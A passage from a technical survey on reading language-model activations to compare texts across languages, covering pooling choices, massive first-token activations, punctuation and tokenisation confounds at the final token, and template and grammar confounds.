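For the six tokens of the English river sentence, the weights run from 1/21 to 6/21, so the full stop gets 29% of the weight, compared with 17% in a plain average. The last of the nine French tokens gets 20%, so this method gives more weight to the last token of the shorter text.

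*Max pooling* takes the largest value of each coordinate across the tokens. According to *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, it strengthens signals that are active in only a few tokens, which averaging dilutes, but it is more sensitive to outliers. It also makes cosine similarity depend on the choice of coordinate axes. If we rotate a model's residual stream without changing its predictions, as in the *SliceGPT* proof, the means rotate with it, so the cosines between them stay the same. The max-pooled vectors don't simply rotate, so their cosines can change.

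A researcher can also change the input so that the final token is more likely to hold the meaning. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2026) includes a method that places each sentence in an English template with a request for its meaning "in one word". The model must then summarize the sentence to predict the next word, and every input ends with the same token. But because the template is in English, the result partly reflects how well the model relates each language to English. To avoid this, Al Ali and colleagues devised a template without instructions. It lists five descriptions in the language under study, each with the name of the thing described, and then adds the sentence as a sixth description. They read the representation at the token just before the model would give the name.

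### What comparisons of pooling methods found

Most comparisons test how well a classifier can use the pooled vector. The largest, *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026), covers 19 pooling rules, three models and 17 concepts, such as academic tone, toxicity and hedging. It uses 37,693 English passages, most 300 to 500 tokens long. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) compares pooling rules in a Llama model fine-tuned to classify texts, *M3DR* (2025) in a Gemma-based document retrieval system, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) in locating the step where an AI agent made a mistake. Higher scores in the table are better, but they are comparable only within a row.

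| Source and test | Score | Final token | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal, Llama-3.1-8B | AUC | 0.777 | 0.767 |
| Agarwal, Gemma-2-9B | AUC | 0.764 | 0.775 |
| Agarwal, Mistral-7B | AUC | 0.751 | 0.768 |
| *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, 5 categories | F1 | 0.853 | 0.864 |
| *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, 14 categories | F1 | 0.866 | 0.851 |
| *M3DR*, document search | NDCG@5 | 49.3 | 35.9 |
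| *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Qwen3.5-9B, one dataset | Accuracy (%) | 29.1 | 39.2 |

The difference between the final token and the mean is small in most rows, and neither wins consistently. For each model, Agarwal used the layer where the mean did best, which slightly favours the mean, but the final token still scored higher on Llama. The best rule overall, a window-based one that Agarwal calls hierarchical, had an average AUC of 0.780 and beat the final token by 0.042 to 0.113 on concepts of medium difficulty. Averaging only the last four tokens scored 0.760, slightly worse than the final token alone (0.764), so a short average isn't a safe compromise.

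Smaller tests also give mixed results. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the mean scored higher than the final token for sentiment in all three models, but only by 0.006 to 0.015 in AUC, and none of the differences was significant. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, the final token was best for environmental themes, and max pooling for social and governance themes.

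The two large differences in the table point in opposite directions. *M3DR* favors the final token, but it trains models to represent a whole document as one vector, which can teach them to gather a summary in that token. Its result is therefore weak evidence about an ordinary language model. The agent study favors the mean, taken over everything in one step of an agent's work, and suggests that the state at the final token "mostly reflects what comes next". However, the two methods tied for this model on one of the study's four datasets.

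Two ways of choosing tokens can also give classifiers that perform almost equally well but similarity scores that differ, because a trained classifier can learn to ignore directions unrelated to the concept, whereas a cosine counts every direction. Studies that compare languages are therefore more relevant here. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) computed the average difference between a model's activations for English texts and for their translations, then added it to the model's activations to improve its answers in the other language. They found that averaging activations over tokens (mean pooling) worked consistently better than using the last token's activations.

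Al Ali and colleagues tested whether a language's similarity to English predicts how well a model performs in that language, using 997 parallel sentences in 44 languages and six models. For reading comprehension, position-weighted pooling gave the best prediction in three models, the English template in two and the list of descriptions in one. The plain mean and the unprompted final token never came first. For sorting texts by topic, the English template was repeatedly the best, probably because that task also used English prompts. Each winner was the best of more than twenty combinations of pooling rule and score, so a narrow win is weak evidence that one method is better.

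### Averages over a prompt and over generated text

Averaging works differently when the model has written the text itself. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described by 1,024 image captions and had it write 128 tokens about each. They then used CKA to compare the arrangement of the model's vectors for the captions with the arrangement of a separate vision model's vectors for the images. Averaging over the generated tokens gave a closer match than any single generated token.

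Averaging over the prompt's tokens did not help in the same way. The average was only about as good as the best single tokens near the end of the prompt. With the same caption, the averages scored 0.410 for generated text and 0.184 for prompts. This comparison used the final layer, but Wang and colleagues found that prompt vectors do best at intermediate layers, so the gap may be smaller there.

They also checked whether averaging raises the score merely by smoothing out noise. They added random noise to the averaged vectors and compared the scores with and without it. The clean averages scored higher when captions and images matched but not when they shuffled the pairs, so averaging helped only when the captions and images shared meaning.

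The prompt result seems to conflict with Acevedo and colleagues' finding that averaging over input tokens clearly helps. The two studies differ in model, layer, type of text and what they compare the vectors with, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Captions inside an instruction may behave differently from long sentences in novels, so averaging may not help for every kind of input.

### When the first token dominates the average

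An average can also make any two texts look almost identical. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) compared pairs of words using a plain average over all tokens, and the cosine was about 1.000 for essentially any pair, including random ones. A single token at the start had such a large vector that it determined the average by itself.

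Very large activations at the first token are common in language models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that they can be hundreds or thousands of times larger than those of other tokens, and identifies the MLP as their main source. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them through several models. One or two early modules write extreme values into a few coordinates, the residual stream carries them through the middle of the model, and late modules cancel them by writing their opposites. In Llama 2 7B, the large activations appear in the second of 32 layers and disappear in the 31st. In Qwen3 8B, they appear in the seventh of 36 layers and last until the final two.

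The vector at the first token is nearly the same whatever the text. If the tokeniser puts a start marker before every text, the vector at that marker is exactly the same each time, because causal attention prevents it from using any later token. This is presumably why Agarwal got an AUC of 0.50, which is chance, when reading the first token.

A small calculation shows how much damage this does. Take two unrelated texts of ten tokens each. Both begin with the same vector of length 1,000, and their other nine vectors have length 20. Suppose that the nine vectors all point one way in the first text and another way in the second, and that these two directions are perpendicular to each other and to the shared vector. Each text's own content then adds up to a vector of length 9 × 20 = 180, and the cosine between the two averages is

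$$\frac{1000^2}{1000^2+180^2}\approx 0.97$$

Without the first token, the cosine would be 0. This example gives the content its greatest possible influence, because the nine vectors in each text reinforce one another. If they were perpendicular to one another, their sum would have a length of only 60 and the cosine would be 0.996. Position weighting reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When the vectors reinforce one another, it lowers the cosine from 0.97 to 0.46.

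This error produces the layer profile that researchers would expect if languages shared a common representation in the middle layers. The large values exist only between an early layer and a late one, so the average cosine between languages rises sharply near the start, stays close to 1 through the middle and falls near the end. Unrelated texts would give the same curve, so comparing matched with shuffled pairs reveals the mistake.

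The usual remedy is to leave out the first token. Cárdenas Piepereit did this for the decoder-only models, and Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, discarded the start marker's activation at every layer of Gemma-3-27B before averaging. This isn't always enough. Sun and colleagues note that full stops and newlines can also have very large activations. A final-token reading can have the same problem if the text ends in a full stop or newline.

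It is therefore worth computing the length of every token's vector at every layer before pooling. If a few are far longer than the rest, researchers can leave them out or scale every vector to length 1 before averaging. In the example above, scaling lowers the cosine from 0.97 to about 0.01. But scaling discards any meaningful differences in length, so researchers should report whether they scaled the vectors.

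### Matching the position to the question

The final token is the right choice for questions about what the model will do next, such as whether it is about to give the same answer in two languages. The reading should come from the exact position where the model would start its answer, because the model makes its prediction there.

For questions about the meaning of a sentence, an average over the sentence's own tokens is the better default, particularly for long sentences. The average should leave out the first token, any other token with an unusually large vector, and any instructions around the sentence. The evidence for this choice is stronger for translations than for other kinds of text, so it's sensible to compute the final-token profile as well. If languages seem to converge in the averages but not at the final token, the result depends on the pooling rule, and the report should include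 both profiles.

For text the model has written, the average should include only the generated tokens, not the prompt. If the question concerns one fact in a sentence, such as the country in a statement about Riga, the researcher should also read the representation at the token where the sentence states that fact, since the representation at the final token may not encode it.

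## How trailing punctuation and spacing distort final-token readings

A final-token reading uses the vector at the last token of the text. For the river pair, that token is a full stop in English and the word fragment "vier" in French. The similarity score therefore depends partly on what the sentences mean and partly on how similar a full stop and "vier" are. How much each contributes changes from layer to layer.

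### Why the lowest layers suffer most

At the embedding layer, the final token's vector is simply that token's row in the embedding table. Every text that ends in a full stop has the same vector there, whether it is about a river or a tax return. The river pair's score is the cosine between the rows for the full stop and "vier", and any other pair of texts with those two endings would get the same score. (GPT-2 also adds a vector for each position, so texts of different lengths differ slightly.)

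The rest of the text reaches the final position only through attention, one block at a time. For a text that ends in token $w$, we can split the residual stream at the final position into two parts:

$$x_T^{\ell}=t^{\ell}(w)+c^{\ell}$$

The token part $t^{\ell}(w)$ is the average of the final token's residual-stream vector at layer $\ell$ over many texts that end in $w$. The context part $c^{\ell}$ is the remainder, which depends on the text before $w$. It is zero at layer 0 and usually grows with depth, because every block can add more information from the text, while the embedding is added only once. The final token also influences MLP outputs in the first blocks, because the input to those MLPs still consists largely of that token's embedding.

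A toy case shows how much this can matter. Suppose the token part has length 3 at every layer, and the context part has length 1 low in the network and 9 high up. Suppose also that the two parts are perpendicular, and that different endings have perpendicular token parts. Translations have identical context parts, and unrelated sentences have perpendicular ones. The cosine between two final-token vectors is then

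$$\cos=\frac{9e+\|c\|^2m}{9+\|c\|^2}$$

where $e$ is 1 if the texts have the same ending and 0 if not, and $m$ is 1 if they are translations and 0 if they are unrelated. The denominator is 10 in the low layer and 90 in the high one.

| Pair of texts | Low layer | High layer |
|---|---|---|
| Translations, same ending | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Translations, different endings | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unrelated sentences, same ending | 0.9 | 0.1 |
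| Unrelated sentences, different endings | 0 | 0 |

In the low layer, two unrelated sentences that both end in a full stop score far higher than a sentence and its translation that end differently. The translation pair's score rises from 0.1 there to 0.9 in the deeper layer. The pair's context parts were identical at both depths, so the whole rise comes from the final token losing its weight, even though it looks like two languages converging on a shared meaning.

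### False differences and inflated scores

Inconsistent endings create false differences. If a fifth of the French sentences in a dataset lack a full stop and everything else matches, the average score in the toy case falls from 1.0 to 0.82 in the low layer and to 0.98 in the high one. A researcher who compared this profile with one for Spanish, where every sentence had a full stop, might conclude that French differs more from English in the early layers. The same problem arises between datasets when one comes from headlines or captions, which often have no closing punctuation.

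Uniform endings cause the opposite error by raising every pair's score. If all the texts end in a full stop, unrelated sentences score 0.9 in the low layer. No language looks worse than another, but a high score no longer shows that the model represents translations similarly.

Comparing translations with randomly re-paired texts reveals the inflation but doesn't remove all the influence of the ending. The similarity gap between translations and re-paired texts is 0.1 in the low layer and 0.9 in the high one, whether all the texts end the same way or the English texts end one way and the French texts another. The gap therefore grows ninefold even though the translations' context parts match perfectly in both layers.

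Questions cause a further problem because they usually translate into questions. Suppose half the sentences in a dataset are questions, and both languages use the same question mark and full stop. Matched pairs then always end in the same mark, but shuffled pairs do so only half the time. In the low layer, the shuffled score falls to 0.45 and the gap rises from 0.1 to 0.55, so the model appears to capture shared meaning when the increase comes only from shared punctuation. Shuffling questions only with questions and statements only with statements fixes this.

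### Where real layers depart from the toy case

In real models the two parts aren't perpendicular, and the context part need not grow steadily. Some evidence suggests that context strongly shapes punctuation vectors by the end of a network. *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings* (2022) compared matching tokens in pairs of paraphrases and found that, in the last layer, cosines varied more widely for punctuation marks than for other tokens. But it studied BERT, in which every token can draw on the words after it as well as before it, so the result may not carry over to the models discussed here.

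The ending can also matter in the upper layers, because the model uses the final vector to predict the next token. *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* (2023), which compares sentences by how a model would continue them, gives the example of "The dog ate the bone" with and without a full stop. After the full stop, the next word is likely to start with a capital letter, but without it the sentence may continue. Similarly, in the river pair, the model has to begin a new sentence after "January." but may predict a comma, a year or the missing full stop after "janvier". The context parts of the two translations would therefore differ even if the model represented their meaning identically.

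The largest departure comes from the very large activations described in the previous section. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that in LLaMA2-7B they occur at the first token and also at the first full stop or newline in the text. They appear in layer 2, always in the same two coordinates, and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. A one-sentence text usually contains only one full stop, at the end, so its final token should be one of these. (This is an inference, since the paper doesn't study final-token similarity.)

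Sun and colleagues report that the four largest values in one LLaMA2-7B hidden state are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median is 0.2. Even if the full stop has only the smaller two, they give its vector a length of about 930. The other 4,094 coordinates, at a typical size of 0.4, would have a length of only about 26 on their own. Two such vectors would have a cosine of about 0.999 even if they had nothing else in common. In this model, the token part would be much larger than the context part throughout the middle layers, where many studies look for meaning shared between languages.

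Later blocks can't easily correct this. Sun and colleagues (2026) found that intermediate modules typically add values to these coordinates that are a hundred to a thousand times smaller than those already there.

The tokens with large values vary by model. The 2024 paper found these values only at the first token in LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, so a closing full stop should not have them in those models. In LLaMA2-70B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, they also occur at other punctuation marks and at some words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of". In LLaMA2-7B, of the full stops in a text, only the first has them. The final full stop would therefore have extreme values in a one-sentence text but not in a two-sentence text, even though the token is the same.

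The start marker also affects the reading. *House of Cards* (2024) found that Mistral-7B has these large values at the first full stop when the input has no start marker, and at the marker instead when it has one. Two researchers could therefore get very different profiles from the same final token in the same model if only one of them let the tokeniser add its usual marker.

In some models, ordinary tokens also become attention sinks partway through the network. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports tokens in DeepSeek-14B that behave normally up to layer 22, where an MLP turns them into very long vectors that point in almost the same direction as the first token's. These tokens carry little meaning, and the effect lasts 2 to 22 layers. It appears in several Qwen families but not in Llama 3.1 or Phi-4. The examples come from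 long reasoning texts, at positions such as 1,120 and 2,768, so short sentences may not trigger it. In long documents, it could explain a sudden jump in similarity at one middle layer.

### Two experiments on truth, and one on similarity

Vicidomini's study of truth tests the effect of a closing full stop. Paired statements such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" end in different tokens, "star" and "planet", when there is no full stop. Adding one makes both statements end in the same token, so any difference between their final vectors must have come through attention.

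The test score is again the AUC, the chance that a true statement outscores a false one, with ties counted as one half. With the full stop, every vector at layer 0 is the same, so every comparison ties and the AUC is exactly 0.500. Without the full stop, the AUC at layer 0 averaged 0.534 over six small models and ranged from 0.480 to 0.549. Truth appeared slightly readable before any block had run, but the extra 0.034 can only reflect the words themselves, for instance because some words appear more often as true answers than as false ones in the dataset.

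That effect is small, but leaving out the full stop changed one of the study's main results. To test whether a single direction captures truth, Vicidomini compared it with a full linear probe, which can combine information from every direction. With the full stop, the probe's AUC was 0.094 higher on average, so the single direction missed some of the information. Without the full stop, the gap fell to 0.016 on average and was zero in one model and negative in another. A researcher who left out the full stop would have concluded that truth is one-dimensional, when the direction largely reflected which word came last.

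The truth directions fitted with and without the full stop had a cosine of only 0.474, an angle of about 62 degrees. Vicidomini also fitted a direction for each category of fact, such as continents or official languages, and computed the cosine between every two categories. These cosines were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.775 between the two versions. This suggests that set scores may tolerate a change of ending better than pairwise cosines do, though it is one comparison on one kind of task.

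A test from April 2026 seems to be evidence against this. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi compared plain statements ending in a full stop with the same statements inside a prompt that asked whether they were correct and ended in "Answer:". The truth directions for the two were often very different. To check whether the colon was responsible, they replaced it with a full stop, so that both inputs ended in the same token. This barely changed the prompt's truth directions, especially in the later layers, where truth becomes readable, and they remained just as far from those of the plain statements.

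The two results are compatible because the endings varied in different ways. In Vicidomini's version without the full stop, the last token changed with the answer. In the April test, every statement in a set ended in the same mark. Poulis and colleagues subtract the average activation before fitting a direction, which removes whatever a shared ending adds to every text. Swapping the mark could shift every vector a long way and leave the truth direction unchanged. Without this subtraction, the cosine between an English text that ends in a colon and a French one that ends in a full stop would reflect the full shift.

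Neither experiment measured similarity across languages, so neither shows how much a missing full stop would shift an English–French profile. The closest evidence comes from English sentences. *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* tested how well cosine-type baselines agree with human similarity ratings on seven collections of sentence pairs, before and after adding a full stop to every sentence that lacked one. A score of 100 means perfect agreement.

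| Model and reading | Original endings | Full stops added |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B, final token | 17.0 | 22.4 |
| Falcon-7B, mean over tokens | 24.5 | 24.1 |
| LLaMA-13B, final token | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| LLaMA-13B, mean over tokens | 29.6 | 30.9 |

Adding the missing full stops raised the final-token scores by a third to a half and barely changed the averages. (The 15.2 is the mean of the seven published scores for that row.) The effect varied widely between collections. LLaMA-13B's final-token score rose from 2.3 to 21.9 on STS15 but fell slightly on STS-B, from 18.8 to 18.2. Perhaps some collections had more inconsistent endings than others, but the paper doesn't report how many sentences were changed in each. In both models, the final token still agreed less well with human ratings than the average did.

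### Endings in different scripts

Across languages, adding the missing full stops is only a partial solution, because many scripts have their own sentence mark. These are the usual conventions:

| Language | End of a statement | End of a question |
|---|---|---|
| English | . | ? |
| French | . | ? with a space before it |
| Greek | . | ; |
| Chinese | 。 | ？ |
| Hindi | । | ? |
| Urdu | ۔ | ؟ |
| Thai | usually no mark | usually no mark |

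Chinese, Hindi and Urdu end statements with different characters from the English full stop, so each mark has its own embedding. A correctly punctuated Chinese translation of the river sentence ends in 。, so its layer-0 score against the English sentence is the cosine between the embeddings of two punctuation marks. Training may bring these embeddings closer together, since the marks occur in similar places, but none of the experiments above tested this. Until someone measures it for the model in question, a lower early-layer score for Chinese or Hindi than for French may be partly due to punctuation.

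Less common punctuation marks can cause more trouble. Many tokenisers break a character that isn't in their vocabulary into bytes, the units in which computers store text. The Hindi mark takes up three bytes. If the tokeniser has no single token for it, the final token is only its last byte, which also forms part of many unrelated characters. In Greek, the question mark looks like an English semicolon and is often the same character, so a Greek question may end in the same token as an unfinished English list.

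Question marks and full stops have different embeddings and also affect the model differently. In experiments on GPT-2 by Chauhan and colleagues, full stops mattered mainly in the early layers and question marks in the late ones. A layer-by-layer similarity profile that mixes statements and questions may therefore average two different curves. In French, the space before a question mark can also make it a different token from the English one.

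Novels, a popular source of parallel sentences, contain many closing quotation marks. American English usually puts the full stop inside them and British English often puts it outside, while French uses « and » with spaces. So an English line of dialogue may end in a quotation mark while its French translation ends in a full stop, especially if the translator marks speech with a dash.

### Spaces, newlines and merged tokens

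Spacing causes the same problems and is harder to notice. Most tokenisers attach a space to the word that follows it, so " January" is a single token. If a text ends with a space after its full stop, that space has no word to join and usually becomes its own token, so the final-token reading is the vector of a space. Files saved on Windows can cause a similar problem because each line ends in a carriage return as well as a newline. A program that removes only the newline leaves an invisible carriage return at the end of every text from that file.

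A trailing space can also mislead the model about what comes next. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied inputs that stop partway through a token the model would normally receive whole. Given "natural language processin", Llama-3.2-1B assigned the obvious next letter, "g", a probability of only 0.002. Its tokeniser always encodes "processing" as one token, so the model had learned that a separate "in" at this point means the word isn't "processing". Similarly, a trailing space suggests that the next token won't be an ordinary word that begins with a space.

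Xu and colleagues tested whether models could finish repeating a sentence. When the prompt ended partway through a token, accuracy fell by 60% to 95%, and larger models did no better. The study measured predictions rather than similarity, but a model computes its prediction from the final token's vector, so that vector must differ from the one for a cleanly ended text.

Several characters at the end of a text can also merge into one token. In the code that Xu and colleagues examined, six of the seven tokenisers put 50% to 68% of punctuation marks inside longer tokens, while Gemma's put 16% to 33% there. For example, the closing ")" of a Python function can share a token with the colon after it. In ordinary prose, a full stop may merge with a closing quotation mark or a newline. Adding a quotation mark after "January." may then change the last token without changing the number of tokens.

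Adding the same character to the end of two texts may not give them the same final token, because the tokeniser can merge that character with the one before it. Suppose a researcher adds a newline to both river sentences before tokenising them. Llama 3's tokeniser can combine a full stop and a newline into one token, so the English text ends in that merged token. The French text has no full stop, so its final token is a plain newline.

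Shortening Chinese texts requires care because Chinese has no spaces between words and a token can span two words. In the tokenisers that Xu and colleagues tested, between 14% and 25% of word boundaries fell inside a token. Cutting a Chinese sentence after a complete word can therefore change its last token and, as in the "processin" example, lead the model to predict something other than the natural continuation.

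### Diagnostics

The easiest check is to count how often each token comes last in each language and dataset, and tabulate the most common ones. The table should show token IDs as well as characters, since a normal space and a non-breaking one look the same in print. Including the last three tokens also helps, because a merged ending or a stray space is easier to recognise with its neighbours. If 98% of the English texts end in a full stop and 70% of the French ones do, the datasets need cleaning before anyone compares their profiles.

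Layer 0 provides a second check that takes no extra computation. In a model without position vectors, two texts with the same final token have a layer-0 cosine of 1, apart from rounding. Any variation in the layer-0 scores, including a difference between two languages, must therefore come from different final tokens. Passing this check confirms that the final tokens match, but it can't show how strongly the shared token affects the layers above.

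To measure how much the ending alone changes the vector, researchers can compute the cosine at each layer between the same English sentences with and without their full stops. They can then compute the English–French score with full stops in both languages, in neither, only in English, and only in French. If the scores for two languages differ by 0.05 at some layer and removing a full stop changes the score by 0.2, the difference between the languages can't be interpreted.

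Models with very large activations need one more measurement: the cosine between each text's final-token and first-token vectors at every layer. Wong and colleagues counted a token as affected when this cosine was above 0.95. If the final tokens exceed that threshold in the middle layers, their similarity to one another is weak evidence that the texts are similar.

### Remedies and their costs

Applied to the river pair, the four usual remedies give these readings:

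| Remedy | English reading | French reading |
|---|---|---|
| One common ending | full stop after "January" | full stop after "janvier" |
| A common suffix | last token of the suffix | last token of the suffix |
| Dropping punctuation | "January" | "vier" |
| Averaging | mean over the sentence's tokens | mean over the sentence's tokens |

The simplest remedy is to give every text the same ending by removing trailing spaces and newlines, then adding a full stop wherever one is missing. This corrects the false difference in the river pair, but it raises every pair's score and, in a model like LLaMA2-7B, could push them all close to 1. It also creates a trade-off in other scripts, such as Chinese, where an English full stop makes the final tokens match but looks unnatural, while keeping 。 leaves them different. Replacing a question mark with a full stop changes the sentence's function, so it's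 better to analyse questions separately.

A common suffix adds the same token or tokens, including any punctuation, to the end of every text. Tokenising the text first and then appending the suffix's token numbers prevents tokens from merging across the join. With causal attention, the suffix doesn't change the activations at earlier tokens. The suffix works in any script and gives the model at least one more position at which to collect information about the text. But it shares the drawback of uniform endings, and any words in it also affect the reading. When Poulis and colleagues left out the word "Answer" and its punctuation, the truth directions moved back close to those for plain statements. This suffix had a far larger effect than the choice between a colon and a full stop.

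Dropping punctuation means reading at the last word, much as Acevedo and colleagues did when they removed the final two tokens. If the punctuation is a separate token, this doesn't require running the model again, because the activation at "January" is the same whether or not a full stop follows. However, the final tokens now differ in nearly every pair, which makes the lowest layers even less comparable. The identity of the last word can also affect the result, as it did in Vicidomini's experiment. Translations often end in words that don't correspond. For example, a natural Chinese version of the river sentence puts "January" earlier and ends in 了, a particle that marks the change of state.

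Averaging across tokens makes the full stop only one of six tokens in the English sentence's reading, and the human-rating experiment suggests that this largely solves the problem of missing full stops. Kirtane and Huang also preferred averaging for comparing languages. Averaging fails if the full stop has a very large vector, unless the researcher leaves that token out.

Averaging can also make other measurements less stable. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compared how reliably the final token and the average recover a concept's direction. In the model it calls E2B, the final token's reliability was higher than the average's by 0.129 in English and 0.279 in Hausa. In Yoruba it was lower by 0.216, but the uncertainty interval ran from −0.483 to 0.052, so the two methods may not differ there. The better method may depend on the language,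 so using one for all languages may favour some over others.

If the final token has to stay, it is useful to subtract its token part as well as giving the texts a common ending or suffix. This means averaging the final vectors of all texts in a language that share an ending, then subtracting that average from each vector before taking cosines. In the toy case, this leaves only the context parts, and translations score 1.0 at both depths whatever their endings. However, the average also contains whatever the texts in that language have in common, so the cosines no longer measure how far apart the languages are overall. The method also needs many texts for each ending.

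The subtraction leaves a zero vector at layer 0, the embedding layer, so a cosine there has no meaning. Vicidomini's category directions come from differences between statements with the same final token, and all 528 cosines between these directions were exactly 1.0000 at that layer. The differences there are all zero, so the software presumably returned the same default direction every time.

For a dataset of sentences like the river pair, a sensible procedure is to add the missing French full stops, keep questions separate, and compute the profile at the full stop after subtracting the average for that ending. The researcher can then repeat the measurement at the last word using the same run. If the English and French representations become more similar between layers 5 and 15 at the full stop but not at "January" and "vier", the increase may depend on what the model does at the end of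 a sentence, and the researcher should report which token was used.

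## Matching templates, wording and tokenisation across datasets and languages

Two texts that end in the same token can still differ in template, grammar, vocabulary, preceding instruction and token count. Such a difference is a *formatting confound* when it varies with what the researcher wants to study. For example, if every French text in a dataset is inside a chat template and no English text is, the French–English similarity score depends on the template as well as the language.

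### Chat templates

Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers show where each turn begins and ends. A *chat template* adds these markers to a prompt. A base model, the version before this training, normally receives plain text. Researchers who compare the two often give each its usual input, so they change the input along with the model.

Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, measured how much this matters for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Nakamura ran the base and chat versions of each model on the same prompts, with and without the chat version's template. This gives four activations per prompt at every layer, all from the residual stream at the last prompt token. The usual comparison subtracts the base model's activation for the plain prompt from the chat model's activation for the templated one. We can split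 that difference into two parts:

$$h_{\text{chat}}(\text{templated})-h_{\text{base}}(\text{plain})=\big[h_{\text{chat}}(\text{templated})-h_{\text{base}}(\text{templated})\big]+\big[h_{\text{base}}(\text{templated})-h_{\text{base}}(\text{plain})\big]$$

The first bracket compares the two models on identical input. The second measures the template's effect on the base model, which doesn't depend on chat training. Giving both models the template removes the second bracket.

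Nakamura collected these differences for 200 harmful requests, made each one a column of a matrix, and computed the matrix's *effective rank*. This is the number of perpendicular directions needed to capture 95% of the columns' total squared length. If $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ are the matrix's singular values, which measure how much of it lies along each direction, the effective rank is the smallest $k$ for which

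$$\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_k^2\;\ge\;0.95\sum_i\sigma_i^2$$

For example, if the squared singular values are 90, 6, 3 and 1, the first direction accounts for 90% of the total and the first two account for 96%, so the effective rank is 2. A low effective rank means training moved the activations along only a few directions.

Nakamura reports ranks as fractions of the model's width. Converted to numbers of directions and averaged over layers, they are approximately:

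| Model | Usual comparison | Both models templated | Reduction | Both templated, control shift subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 | 12 | 3.9 times | 41 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 34 | 17 | 2.0 times | 43 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34 | 16 | 2.2 times | 59 |

At least half of the rank in the usual comparison therefore came from the template. (The paper's closing advice describes the error as overstating how concentrated the change is, but a higher rank means the change is less concentrated.)

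For the last column, Nakamura subtracted the average change on 200 harmless factual questions from the change on each harmful request. This removes the shift that chat training caused in both kinds of input and leaves its effect specific to harmful requests. The rank rises because the shared shift was the largest single direction, and what remains is more varied. Subtracting the harmful requests' own average raised the rank further, to between 76 and 80. A researcher who wants to know how concentrated the whole change is should match the templates but skip the control subtraction, which is for isolating what is specific to one type of input.

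Even when both models get the same template, only the chat model has been trained on its markers, so the difference between the models still includes what the chat model learned about them. Comparing the models on plain prompts too is a useful check. The activations Nakamura collected make this possible, but it isn't one of the paper's four comparisons. If a result holds in both formats, the template is unlikely to be responsible. The number of prompts also has to match. At one middle layer of Llama, the effective rank rose from 9 with 50 prompts to 16 with 100 and 17 with 200.

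### Sentences with the same grammar

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, tested how much similarity grammar can produce without any shared meaning. They paired about 2,000 short English sentences with sentences that had the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings. For example, they paired "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" with "A clever fox hid behind a bush". Word overlap within a pair averaged only 0.1.

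They used a nearest-neighbour score, calculated in both directions. For each sentence in one set, the score takes its nearest neighbour and finds how close the partners of those two sentences are in the other set, as a nearest-neighbour rank. If the average rank is $\bar r$ among the other set's $N$ sentences, the score is $1-2\bar r/N$, which is about 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance.

In DeepSeek-V3, joining the vectors of the last six tokens end to end gave a score above 0.7 at every layer, and averaging them gave a score above 0.4. Randomly paired sentences scored about 0. With 2,000 sentences, a score of 0.7 corresponds to an average rank of 300, where chance would give 1,000. Grammar therefore clearly affects which sentences are close together, but it is far from determining the exact neighbours.

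Averaging lowers the score because it discards word order, but paraphrases, like the translations described earlier, scored higher with averages. Paraphrase similarity was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, whereas grammatical similarity stayed roughly level. Similarity that is already high in the first layers is therefore more likely to reflect sentence form than meaning.

The dataset probably makes the effect look larger than in ordinary text. It contains only 96 grammatical patterns, so about 22 sentences share each one, and both sets can form the same clusters. The result still matters for comparing languages. French translations often keep the English word order, while Turkish ones usually move the verb to the end, so French could score higher than Turkish partly for that reason. Re-pairing the texts at random wouldn't reveal this, because it removes the match in both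 form and meaning. A stricter control pairs each English sentence with the translation of a different sentence that has the same grammatical pattern.

Another option is to remove some of the grammar from the vectors. Acevedo and colleagues averaged the vectors of sentences with the same grammatical pattern, then removed each vector's component along this average. At the best layer, a classifier's accuracy at identifying the pattern fell from 85% to 10%. The correct paraphrase was among the three closest sentences by cosine similarity for 90% of sentences, up from 85%. But the nearest-neighbour similarity between paraphrases fell, especially in the central layers, so the correction may remove some meaning too.

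It's important to remove only the component along the average. In a related test, subtracting a whole vector from the representations of both sentences in a pair produced a strong similarity that wasn't there before. If each pair has its own vector, subtracting it adds the same new component to both representations.

### Shared words

Two sentences can also have similar representations because they share words. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that kept most of the words but changed the meaning. For "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building", the paraphrase was "The building contains the parked motorcycle" and the distractor replaced "inside" with "outside". A layer passed if the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to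 the distractor. If the three distances were in random order, a layer would pass a third of the time.

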